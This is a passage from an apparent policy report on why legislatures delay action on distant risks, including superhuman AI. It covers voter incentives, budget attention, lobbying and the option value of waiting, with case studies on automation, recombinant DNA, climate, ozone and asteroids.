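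This study's own checks suggest that votes depended on who received the money rather than on timing, although people often cite it as proof that voters are shortsighted. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either, and spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Voters may simply like direct payments, and an AI safety rule would not provide any.

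The study is also about presidents rather than legislators. Members of Congress probably face similar incentives, since Healy and Malhotra cite an earlier estimate that about $14,000 of local federal spending won a congressional incumbent one more vote.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that researchers have misjudged voters. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent wanted the reverse. Participants also judged an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Extra spending on prevention raised the share who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief, even though the description said the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. In real referendums, voters approved nine of eleven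 state measures on disaster preparedness, roughly the usual success rate.

Both studies could be right. The survey told people what the governor had done, but few voters hear about a flood wall that held. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Some legislators may therefore put off prevention because they wrongly expect voters to punish them for choosing it.

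People do seem less willing to support a policy when its benefits are further off, though perhaps not because they are impatient. In 2008 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked Americans about a plan to raise taxes and trim benefits in Social Security, the public pension system, to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some participants read that without the plan the crisis would come in five years, and others read that it would come in 40. Support was nearly 20 percent higher in the five-year version (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*).

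The gap shrank when participants were assured that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping". The date mattered only to people with little trust in government. They doubted that the plan would work, or that future politicians would leave the money alone. In later experiments, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes if the law reserved the money for a specific purpose.

The finding about trust has not held up everywhere. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) describes a Finnish experiment in which people accepted policies that would bring benefits in five to ten years but were less keen on waiting 20 to 30. Their trust in politicians made no difference. Impatience is also hard to measure. Jacobs and Matthews's *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012) used proxies for it such as age, and *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard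 survey questions don't separate a dislike of waiting from a dislike of risk.

These results may understate the difficulty of acting on warnings about AI. Participants in the Social Security experiment read as fact that the system would run short of money. Someone who hears a warning about superhuman AI also has to decide whether the danger is real, and reserving money in a special fund would not settle that question.

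### Time in office

Suppose a measure costs 10 now and saves 100 in twenty years. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the saving is worth about 46 today, so the measure is a bargain. It stays worthwhile unless people discount the future by more than about 12 percent a year. A House member who faces an election in two years sees something different:

| | At the election in two years | After twenty years |
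|---|---|---|
| The member backs the measure | Voters have paid 10 and received nothing | Voters save 100, and whoever is in office can claim the credit |
| The member opposes it | Voters have paid nothing | Voters lose 100, and whoever is in office gets the blame |

To claim the credit in person, the member would have to win ten elections in a row. With a 90 percent chance of winning each, the chance of winning all ten is about 35 percent. The member would still do better to vote yes at those odds, because 35 percent of 46 is 16, which is more than 10. But voters would also have to remember a twenty-year-old vote and feel grateful that a harm never happened. Even if they gave half the credit due, the expected reward would fall to 8, and the member would do better to vote no.

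Postponing the decision until after the election also seems to lose little. Suppose acting costs 10 now and would eventually save 100, and each two-year delay reduces that saving by 10. At every election, members could avoid the immediate cost by giving up 10 in the distant future. After ten delays, there would be no saving left.

This reasoning explains why legislators avoid expensive measures much better than it explains why they refuse cheap ones. In 2005, the House Science Committee rejected Brad Sherman's proposed AI study, whose cost hardly any voter would have noticed.

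Ogami reviewed 57 studies and found mixed evidence that an approaching election makes politicians shortsighted. In one comparison of many countries, democracies passed fewer climate laws in election years. But another study found that US House members of both parties were more likely to vote for environmental measures before an election, and local politicians in Canada were no less willing to invest in infrastructure.

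Governments do sometimes make what Jacobs calls a policy investment, a measure that imposes costs now for benefits that come later. Jacobs, in *Governing for the Long Term*, identifies three hurdles that such a measure must clear, which Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, restates as conditions for success:

- **Electoral safety:** politicians can impose a cost without expecting to lose office over it.
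- **Expected long-term returns:** political leaders broadly agree that the measure will work and that later politicians are unlikely to undo it.
- **Institutional capacity:** political institutions make the investment acceptable to the organised groups that would pay for it.

The third and least obvious condition is that a group's opponents can stop it from shifting the burden of a long-term problem onto others. Jacobs argues that the group would rather shift the burden than invest in a solution, and that it accepts an investment mainly when that easier option is blocked.

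Canada's pension reform of 1998 met all three conditions. Jacobs (2008) recounts in *The Politics of When* that in the mid-1990s actuaries expected contributions to the Canada Pension Plan to rise from 5.6 to 14.2 percent of earnings by 2030, though the plan was in no immediate danger. Ontario's government, which was close to business, wanted to cut benefits and cap contributions. Quebec's government, which had historical ties to the unions, wanted to rely almost entirely on higher contributions. Each province had an effective veto, so neither could push the whole cost onto the other's supporters. They agreed to raise contributions to 9.9 percent within six years, trim benefits slightly and invest the surplus, which was meant to keep the rate there for decades. The federal Liberals could risk this because their opponents on the right were divided.

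Margaret Thatcher was at least as safe in 1986, but she did not get the investment she wanted. Her government proposed replacing Britain's earnings-related state pension with private savings, which would have cost employers more at first and much less later. Employers objected. Because Thatcher's cabinet had almost complete control of policy, employers could hope for an even better deal, and they got one when the government cut future state pensions, leaving future pensioners to bear the cost. The many vetoes in Washington usually slow Congress down, but this case suggests that they can also stop one side from passing its costs to the other.

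Jacobs developed this theory from pensions in four countries, so it needs testing elsewhere. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* applies similar ideas to climate policy in high-income democracies and argues that proportional representation makes politicians electorally safer. But in Canada and Britain, safety came from a divided opposition under first-past-the-post voting. If either system can make politicians safe, researchers need to measure safety before they know what a government did. Otherwise, they could make the theory fit almost any outcome.

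The theory applies only partly to AI. Actuaries could estimate Canada's pension costs because most future pensioners were already working, but the witnesses who answered Sherman in 2003 disagreed by decades about when superhuman AI might arrive, which made it hard to agree on long-term returns. Jacobs also says his argument does not cover problems that do not affect organised groups, and in 2003 few groups thought superhuman AI would affect them.

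### Attention

Legislators who care about a distant risk may still never get to it, because a legislature can deal seriously with only a few subjects at a time. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that governments therefore ignore most problems for long periods and then suddenly react to a few of them.

Their main evidence is how budgets change over time. Researchers calculate how much each part of a budget grew or shrank each year, then plot many years of changes on one chart. If governments made small adjustments each year in response to many unrelated pressures, the chart would look like a bell curve. Actual budgets produce a tall, narrow peak with long tails, because most changes are tiny, moderate ones are rarer than in a bell curve, and very large ones are more common.

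Researchers usually measure this shape with kurtosis. They divide each change's distance from the average by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the changes), raise that number to the fourth power, and average the results across all changes. The fourth power gives extreme changes much more weight. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 of 100 programmes stayed the same, one grew by 50 percent and one shrank by 50 percent, the kurtosis would be 50. Many researchers prefer L-kurtosis, a version that a few extreme values distort less, though Workman and Thomas (2024) report that researchers still debate which measure is best.

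In Denmark's 1986 budget, for example, the median change from the year before was only 1.4 percent, but the energy and environment budget fell by more than 20 percent, while foreign affairs and justice gained 13 percent (Breunig 2006).

Institutions make the bursts sharper. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found that in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, resistance to change increases as a proposal moves through the policy process. This fits the record on AI, which members of Congress found much easier to mention than to legislate on. If the theory is right, many years of mentions and hearings should be followed by a rush of bills, although the theory cannot be used to predict when the rush will come.

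*A general empirical law of public budgets* reports this pattern in many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential, and fits it to a formula called a power law. The formula is less certain than the pattern, because Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that the charts people often use to detect power laws can mislead.

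A bigger problem is that the distribution of budget changes cannot show what caused it. Even if the yearly changes in every programme followed a normal curve, a chart combining steady programmes with volatile ones would have long tails. Wars and recessions also change what a government needs to spend, however attentive its legislators are. A rule requiring companies to test AI models might hardly appear in a budget, so these findings are only indirect evidence about regulation.

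A sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda, known as a focusing event, can start a burst of legislative action. It also makes costs easier to defend. In 1977, US Social Security was close to running out of money, and the crisis was front-page news. Congress responded with what was then the largest peacetime tax increase in US history, which was projected to keep the system solvent for about 50 years. Jacobs thinks the crisis made it politically safe to act but did not determine the solution. Each side had first tried to make the other's supporters pay, but neither had the votes.

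Congress can invest in a distant future when part of the problem is already urgent, but a focusing event can also draw attention to the wrong part. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics attacked the federal government for failing to help the victims. Emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that this criticism was one reason the government came to concentrate on relief.

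Responding to one event can also reduce preparation for another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government shifted its attention to terrorism. Its spending on preparing for natural disasters, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, which was less than a year before Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005.

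A focusing event is useful for a slow risk only if it comes early, does limited damage and resembles the larger danger. ChatGPT nearly met these conditions in Europe, since it arrived before general-purpose AI had caused a disaster. Legislators cannot count on such an event for every risk.

### Organised interests

A safety rule might cost ten firms $10 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. Its benefits would be ten times its costs, but each firm would have good reason to spend heavily on fighting it, while few people would give up an afternoon to defend $10. The ten firms could also agree to share the cost of a lobbyist and would notice if one of them didn't pay. The 100 million people could not easily do that, and each would benefit from the rule whether or not they helped pass it. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument famous in 1965.

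The imbalance is worse when the benefits are slow to arrive. If the savings come in twenty years, some of the people who would benefit are children or not yet born, and the adults may not know that they would benefit, whereas the firms already know that they would have to pay and when.

Lobbying alone is weak evidence that organised interests cause delay, because companies lobby on many subjects, often by talking to legislators who already agree with them. Better evidence would show that legislators vote differently when the pressure on them changes. Ogami describes a study of US House votes on the environment that comes close to showing this. Politicians with large contributions from the oil and gas industry were usually more likely to vote against environmental measures, but tended to vote for them before an election. If the industry were simply funding politicians who sincerely opposed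 such measures, their votes should not have changed before elections.

One study in the same review found that US legislators were less likely to support strict climate measures if many of their constituents worked in carbon-intensive industries. Generous unemployment benefits made those legislators more willing to vote yes, which suggests they were responding to the expected losses in their districts.

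People who took part in Britain's pension reform said employers' demands were critical in settling the cabinet's dispute over the reform's final form.

However, organised groups do not always favour the short term. Their leaders often follow distant developments much more closely than voters do, and Jacobs points out that the next election is an arbitrary date to these leaders. The groups also disagree with one another. US electricity companies with a lot of renewable or gas-fired capacity lobbied for climate legislation in 2009 and 2010, and American firms are more likely to support such laws when their competitors would pay more. Whether business blocks a rule therefore depends partly on how it divides the costs among firms.

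Organised interests probably explain more about the AI bills of the 2020s than about the inaction before them. In 2005 no company sold anything like frontier AI, so an AI safety rule would not have threatened any firm's business. The Science Committee's chairman cited opposition from industry, among others, when he backed out of Sherman's study, but there is no evidence of how much industry's objections mattered.

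## When is it reasonable for a legislature to wait?

A legislator who puts off a decision because of the next election can always claim to be waiting for better evidence. But waiting is sometimes the better choice, whatever the motive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known reason for waiting in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

Collingridge's dilemma is that a government can still change a technology's course while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by then "control has become costly and slow". A parliament in 1900 could easily have set rules for the few cars that existed, but nobody discovered how exhaust turns into smog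 until the 1950s, when millions of people were driving. Similarly, a rule on superhuman AI in 2003 would have hurt almost no existing business, but nobody could have said what it should require.

Control is still possible despite the dilemma. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson notes that governments have cleaned up much of the pollution from cars, though late, and that flying has become extremely safe. Late rules work best when the harm follows a known mechanism. For example, chemists can work out what a new kind of engine will emit because it still burns fuel. The success of late rules also depends on the damage being reversible. Parson puts AI among the hardest cases because the term covers many different activities, so a rule for "AI" may cover too much or too little.

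### A worked example

Suppose a legislature can pass a rule now at a cost of $10 billion, and there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is real. If the legislature waits, it will find out whether the danger is real, but a late rule will cost $25 billion because the technology will have become entrenched. There is also a chance, q, that the legislature finds out too late to do anything, in which case the loss is $200 billion.

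Acting now costs 10 whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing in the 70 percent of cases where the warning is a false alarm. In the other 30 percent, it costs 25 with probability 1 − q and 200 with probability q, which averages 25 + 175q. The average cost of waiting is therefore 0.3 × (25 + 175q).

If there is no chance of being too late, waiting costs 7.5 on average, which is 2.5 less than acting now. This saving is the option value of waiting, or what a legislature gains by delaying a decision until it knows more. The saving shrinks as q, the chance of being too late, rises, and acting now becomes better once q exceeds about 4.8 percent.

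The legislature could also wait but pay for a study. Suppose the study costs 0.5 and halves q, because legislators learn from it what to look for. If q starts at 6 percent, this option costs about 9.6 on average, which is less than acting now or waiting without a study.

| Chance of being too late (q) | Act now | Wait | Study, then decide | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 7.50 | 8.00 | Wait |
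| 1% | 10 | 8.03 | 8.26 | Wait |
| 6% | 10 | 10.65 | 9.58 | Study |
| 10% | 10 | 12.75 | 10.63 | Act now |

With these numbers, the study is the best choice when q is between about 1.9 and 7.6 percent. For a legislature that will wait anyway, the study pays for itself if it lowers q by about one percentage point.

The case for waiting gets much stronger if an early rule might miss its target. Suppose a rule written now has only an even chance of covering the right technology, and a rule that misses leaves the legislature no better off than waiting would have. Acting now then costs 10 plus half the cost of waiting, so it is better than waiting only if q exceeds about 24 percent. Congress would have had this problem in 2003, when the testimony pointed to brain scanning and molecular machines rather than neural networks.

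A larger potential loss has the opposite effect. If the loss from acting too late were 2,000 instead of 200, and an early rule were sure to hit its target, acting now would be better than waiting once q passed about 0.4 percent. Two people who agree on the method can therefore still disagree about whether to act now or wait.

In 2003, the only one of these numbers that Congress could have estimated fairly well for advanced AI was the cost of a study. No witness gave the House Science Committee a probability that advanced AI would be dangerous, an estimate of the loss, or the chance that a later Congress would be too late. Nobody knew what an early rule would cost either, because nobody knew what it should require. The witnesses' dates were 25 to 45 years away, which suggested that there would be time for a later rule, but only if the danger became visible soon enough.

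### The automation scare of the 1960s

In the mid-1960s many Americans feared that computer-controlled machines would put millions out of work. McGee describes a growing "automation panic" in *Confronting Automation*. Unemployment had crept up since the Korean War, and some blamed the machines.

Congress responded quickly. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on creating a national commission on 6 July 1964 (Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower, *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964), and President Johnson signed the law creating it on 19 August. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress had 14 members, including Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. They met for two days a month and published their findings in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

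The commission first checked whether technology was advancing unusually fast. Output per hour worked had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2 percent since then, a substantial increase but not a sharp break. For unemployment to fall, the economy had to grow faster than productivity and the labour force combined, after allowing for shorter working hours, and in the late 1950s it had not. The commission therefore concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." It attributed the general level of unemployment to weak demand, and said technology mainly affected which workers lost their jobs.

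The economy already supported this view. After tax cuts in 1964 and as spending on the Vietnam War rose, unemployment fell from about 5 percent when Johnson signed the law to 3.8 percent when the report came out, according to Conversable Economist (2014). Machines kept improving during that time. The commission recommended government jobs for people who could not find work, a minimum family income and 14 years of free education, but no limits on automation.

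Restraint looks right in this case, because a law to slow automation in 1964 would have sacrificed economic growth to prevent a crisis that did not come. But Congress had asked only about the next ten years, and the commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that it had not tried to deal with "the distant future". Ten years was a manageable period to forecast. One of the commission's background studies found that major innovations by then took about 14 years to get from discovery to market, so most of the technologies that would matter within a decade were already in development, which nobody could say of technologies 40 years away.

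The economist Wassily Leontief criticised the commission in The New York Review of Books that December for avoiding the most relevant questions. He imagined a commission on the employment of horses in 1907, which would have seen the number of working horses rising steadily and predicted that it would keep rising, because tractors had not yet appeared. Leontief thought that machines could replace human workers as they had replaced horses, and that higher government spending would not prevent it.

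Leontief's warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when US unemployment topped 10 percent, but the long-term rise then stopped, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. The commission has therefore been a better guide than Leontief for most of the past 60 years. But his logic is still sound, because a trend can last for decades and then break, and AI that surpassed people at most work could break this one. The commission suggested a permanent body of citizens to watch for social changes and forecast trends. Such a body could have kept returning to Leontief's question. One commissioner, the electricity executive Philip Sporn, objected that it would be "the denial of the essence of a free society".

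### The recombinant DNA bills of 1977

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA in new combinations. In 1973 some biologists worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into one that spread disease. Scientists agreed to postpone certain experiments, and about 150 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of America's medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976 (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

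The guidelines did not bind private companies, though most chose to follow them. Democrats in Congress proposed 14 bills on the subject from mid-1976 to the end of 1978, according to Spivak, Cohen and Adashi's *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (2017). Some would have created study commissions, while others would have required licences and punished violations with fines or prison. Time's *Doomsday* described federal legislation as "impending". Four committees held extensive hearings in 1977, but none of the regulatory bills reached the floor of either chamber.

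Many scientists had lobbied against the recombinant DNA bills. At one conference, 137 delegates signed a letter to Congress opposing Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman's House subcommittee paper, put more blame on procedure. Nearly everyone accepted the NIH guidelines as the right safety standard, but members overloaded the bills with amendments about administrative details. If Zimmerman was right, Congress waited largely by accident rather than because it had weighed the benefits of waiting.

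The accident seems to have done little harm. Johnson writes that by 1978 the guidelines had proved unnecessarily strict. NIH relaxed them several times, and in 1981 exempted research with the strain of bacteria used in about 80 percent of experiments. A law that copied the 1976 guidelines would have been out of date within two years. But Congress could have avoided that problem by letting officials revise the rules, as Zimmerman proposed.

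Researchers still disagree about what to learn from the recombinant DNA case. Parson writes that nobody could reliably estimate the risk in the 1970s, so the absence of a disaster may reflect good judgement or good luck. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, challenges the idea that rules would have held back the industry. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped recombinant DNA work for three months, then adopted its own rules. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had such rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that clear local rules helped companies by reducing the risk that public opposition posed to investors. The presence of Harvard and MIT could explain the cluster instead, but the rules did not drive the industry away.

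Congress also studied the risks while it waited. In 1976, 30 representatives requested a study that became the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). It found that the early fears were mostly unfounded but that work on dangerous microbes still needed strict controls, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*. Meanwhile, NIH had guidelines and a committee to revise them, and it controlled much of the research funding. When Congress put off rules for advanced AI in the 2000s, no agency was doing anything comparable.

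### What a legislature can do while it waits

Even when uncertainty justifies delaying a binding rule, it may not justify refusing to study the danger, fund research or decide what evidence would be enough to act on. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted governments to keep several technical options open and favour technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, rather than simply wait.

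In the worked example, this means reducing both the cost of acting late and the chance that late action comes too late. Suppose a legislature gives an agency emergency powers in advance, so that acting late costs 20 instead of 25. If q is 6 percent, the average cost of waiting falls from 10.65 to 9.24, not counting the cost of preparation.

Parson recommends studying speculative dangers even when the evidence would not meet normal scientific standards, as long as those doing the work are explicit about their uncertainty. Congress got a useful answer of this kind about molecular self-assembly. Where waiting would be too dangerous, Parson wants early rules that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn more, but concedes that this would give experts some of the power that elected legislators now hold.

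Zimmerman's 1978 proposal combined several of these ideas. It would have applied the NIH safety standards to everyone for two years while a commission with no regulatory powers studied the longer term. After a year to 18 months, congressional subcommittees would have reviewed whether the country still needed uniform rules. The bill cleared committee but never reached the House floor. One of the main disputes was over preemption, or how far the federal law would override state and local laws.

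A legislature can also set a trigger, a specific development that would require it to reconsider the question. When the House Science Committee rejected Brad Sherman's AI study in 2005, it could instead have asked the National Science Foundation to report back as soon as a computer could learn an unfamiliar office job from written instructions. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, would have given up little by agreeing, since he did not expect such machines soon. A trigger should describe what machines can do rather than how engineers build them.

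Studies can also replace action, as they did for years on climate change, and legislators don't have to vote when a report finds that a trigger has been met. A stronger version would put a rule into effect automatically unless Congress voted to stop it. The many obstacles to passing a law would then make the rule hard to stop, but legislators who doubted the warning would be much less willing to agree to this version.

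## How long did legislatures take over climate, ozone, asteroids and the year 2000 bug?

Congress studied climate change for decades without limiting it, but it moved faster on some other dangers. It ordered regulators to protect the ozone layer about three years after two chemists warned of the threat to it. It told NASA to search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, although nobody knew of one on its way, and it helped pay to repair computers that could not handle the year 2000. Because Congress received all four warnings, comparing its responses avoids some of the problems of comparing it with European parliaments.

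| | Climate change | Ozone loss | Asteroids | Year 2000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning to Congress | 1956, in a request for research money | 1974, after a scientific paper that June | By 1990, after a near miss in 1989 | 1996, from Senator Moynihan and expert witnesses |
| First hearing mainly on the subject | May 1976, after droughts and food shortages | December 1974, on two bills | March 1993, after a NASA study | April 1996, as the deadline approached |
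| First study Congress ordered | 1980, during an energy crisis | 1975, after the first hearing | 1990, after the same near miss | September 1996, after three hearings |
| First binding rule | 2020, for one family of gases that had substitutes; no general limit on carbon dioxide | 1977, a duty on regulators; they banned most CFC sprays in 1978 | 2005, a search goal for NASA; no rule for companies | September 1996, for Pentagon purchases; no general duty on companies to make repairs |

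Only the climate and ozone warnings clearly count as long-horizon, because most of the harm they described was decades away. Congress heard about the year 2000 bug less than four years before 2000, and a large asteroid could hit next year or not for a million years. "Binding rule" also means something different in each column. A law can ban a company from selling a gas, but for asteroids it can only require NASA to search for them.

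### Climate: many studies and few rules

The oceanographer Roger Revelle gave Congress its first climate warning while asking for research money. He told the House Appropriations Committee in 1956 that by burning coal, oil and gas, people were making "perhaps the greatest geophysical experiment in history". Johnson (2020), in *In 1957, Climate Scientist Warned Congress*, and Hakai Magazine date this testimony to 8 March, but All Our Yesterdays' *Roger Revelle sexes up the dossier to House Committee on Appropriations* (2025) gives 8 February. Revelle returned in May 1957 and said that carbon dioxide could easily rise by about 20 percent, which might turn southern California and much of Texas into "real deserts". Carbon dioxide had risen that much by 2004.

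Congress gave Revelle roughly what he wanted. Money for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort in 1957 and 1958, helped pay for the measurements that showed carbon dioxide rising year after year. He had not asked for limits on fossil fuels, and he admitted that only God knew whether he was right. Counting 64 years from his testimony to the first binding rule therefore overstates Congress's delay.

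President Lyndon Johnson mentioned carbon dioxide in a message to Congress in February 1965, according to SEJ's *A 50th Anniversary Few Remember*. That November, the President's Science Advisory Committee gave a fuller warning in *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965). In a 23-page appendix, climate experts said there could be "marked changes in climate" that no country could control alone. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* calls this the first official warning from scientists to policymakers, but that overlooks Revelle's earlier warnings. Carbon dioxide was one item on a long list of environmental worries, many of which seemed more pressing.

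Scientists and members of Congress discussed the greenhouse effect at air pollution hearings between 1966 and 1970, according to testimony posted by the House Oversight Democrats. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 mainly because of smog, but the act defined pollution broadly, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the definition covered greenhouse gases. Some presidents have since used the act to limit emissions, which Congress never agreed to do directly, and others have weakened those limits.

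The first hearings mainly about climate came in May 1976, according to *Government* (2026), part of a history of climate science from the American Institute of Physics. Pulitzer Center's *Losing Earth Full Text Summary* gives April 1980 instead, but seems to mean the first hearing on the greenhouse effect alone. By 1976 droughts had driven up food prices, and scientists did not yet agree on whether the climate would warm or cool. Two years earlier, a government panel had thought a sudden freeze within a century was possible, though unlikely. A limit on carbon dioxide would have been hard to justify then, and nobody influential proposed one.

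Congress passed the National Climate Program Act in 1978 to coordinate research. The office it created had a few million dollars and no control over other agencies' budgets. Around that time, a scientist told an official that global warming might cause problems in 50 years, and the official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine."

By 1979 scientists were more confident. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late. In 1980 Congress ordered a fuller study from the academy in the Energy Security Act, which also subsidised synthetic fuels that produce more carbon dioxide than comparable fossil fuels. The academy's experts reported in 1983 that they saw "reason for concern, but not panic", and mainly recommended more research, which gave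 members of Congress a respectable reason to wait. The experts failed to account for the 1979 panel's point that clear signs of warming would appear late because the oceans absorb heat.

On 23 June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. His testimony to senators in 1986 and 1987 had attracted much less attention, but this time much of the country was suffering from drought and record heat. Members introduced more climate bills that year than ever before, and hearings peaked in 1989. But the main law that followed, the Global Change Research Act of 1990, funded research and did not limit emissions. The research programme's budget passed $1 billion in 1991, though according to AIP a good part of this was existing spending under a new label. OTA's 1991 report on cutting emissions did not lead to a limit either.

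By then the industries that would have to pay had organised. Dozens of large corporations funded the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits. From about 1990, Republicans regularly brought in the same group of about six scientists to dispute the danger at hearings. In 1993 President Clinton proposed an energy tax, which passed the House but failed in the Senate, and it helped Republicans win Congress the next year. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any climate treaty that did not also set limits for developing countries. That December Clinton's negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which set no such limits, and he never asked the Senate to approve it.

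The House narrowly passed a bill in June 2009 that would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. The bill needed 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents refuse to end debate, and it never reached the floor. According to AIP, companies that relied on fossil fuels spent roughly $1 billion lobbying Congress on climate over about five years, ten times as much as environmental groups and the renewable energy industry. President Obama had also decided to put health care first.

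Since then, Congress has passed two different kinds of climate law. In December 2020 it ordered an 85 percent cut in hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used mainly for cooling, over 15 years. Leading manufacturers supported the law because they already had replacements to sell. In August 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered roughly $370 billion, mostly as tax credits for clean energy and electric cars. They used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is meant for taxes and spending, so the law relied on subsidies rather than limits. It also charged oil and gas companies for methane emissions.

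In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to end the credits for electric cars, cut short those for wind and solar power, and postpone the methane charge until 2034. They largely kept the credits for nuclear power and some other technologies. The vice president broke a tie in the Senate to pass each law.

### Ozone: rules before proof

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, and each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but CFCs last for decades, so by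 the time anyone did, a lot more damage would already be on the way.

A House subcommittee held hearings on 11 and 12 December 1974, reproduced in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Fluorocarbons--impact on health and environment* (1974). The hearings came quickly partly because of an earlier dispute over supersonic airliners. In 1971 Congress refused to subsidise one, mostly because of its noise and cost, and funded three years of research into what such aircraft might do to the upper atmosphere. Some of the scientists involved warned that the exhaust could damage the ozone layer. Members had therefore already heard about ozone loss, and the country had scientists who could check Molina and Rowland's claims.

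A second House committee held hearings from May to July 1975, and that June Congress told NASA to study the upper atmosphere. Lubkin reported in the magazine Physics Today that a federal task force had called the two main CFCs a "legitimate cause for concern". Half of the output of these two gases went into spray cans, which could use other propellants or a pump. Also in June, Oregon banned CFC sprays and Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest aerosol maker, said it would stop using the gases, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

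In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that CFCs deplete ozone but advised the government to postpone regulation. Its scientists assumed that CFC production would grow by 10 percent a year until 1990, nearly quadrupling, and then stay level. Under that assumption, the world would lose 5 to 7 percent of its ozone by 1995 and 30 to 50 percent by 2050, according to figures that History of Information reproduces. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still proposed a phase-out of CFC sprays the following month.

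In August 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act and told the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that endangers public health or welfare. The agency therefore did not have to show that ozone had already disappeared or that anyone had fallen ill. Congress also left the choice of substances to the EPA, so members did not need to settle the chemistry. The agencies had already proposed a ban on the spray-can chemicals under other laws, and they completed it in March 1978, so AIP gives Congress too much credit when it says Congress restricted them in 1977.

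The case for action then seemed to weaken. By 1984 the academy had used better models to lower its estimate of eventual ozone loss, assuming steady emissions, to between 2 and 4 percent. The EPA had not extended its limits to refrigerators, foam or solvents. In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring, which no model had predicted.

The United States and more than 20 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 in March 1988. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had announced its support for international limits in 1986.

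Some opposition in Congress came late. In September 1995 Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, chaired a House hearing on two bills to delay or cancel the end of CFC production, which the treaty required by that December (AIP (1995)). Neither bill became law. Manufacturers had already invested in substitutes by then, so many of them had more to lose from a delay than from the ban.

### Asteroids: a deadline without the money

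In March 1989 an asteroid about 300 metres wide passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only several days later. In 1990 the House Science Committee asked NASA to study how to find and deflect such objects. George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the committee from 1991 to 1994, pursued the subject, and the committee held a hearing on it in March 1993.

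In July 1994 pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. While astronomers were still watching the impacts, the committee asked NASA to find the asteroids and comets more than a kilometre wide that might threaten the Earth. Two SpacePolicyOnline articles differ on when this became a formal mandate. *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* gives 1995, under Brown's leadership, but Brown had lost the chair by then because Republicans had won the House. *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids* gives 1998, when NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of these objects within ten years.

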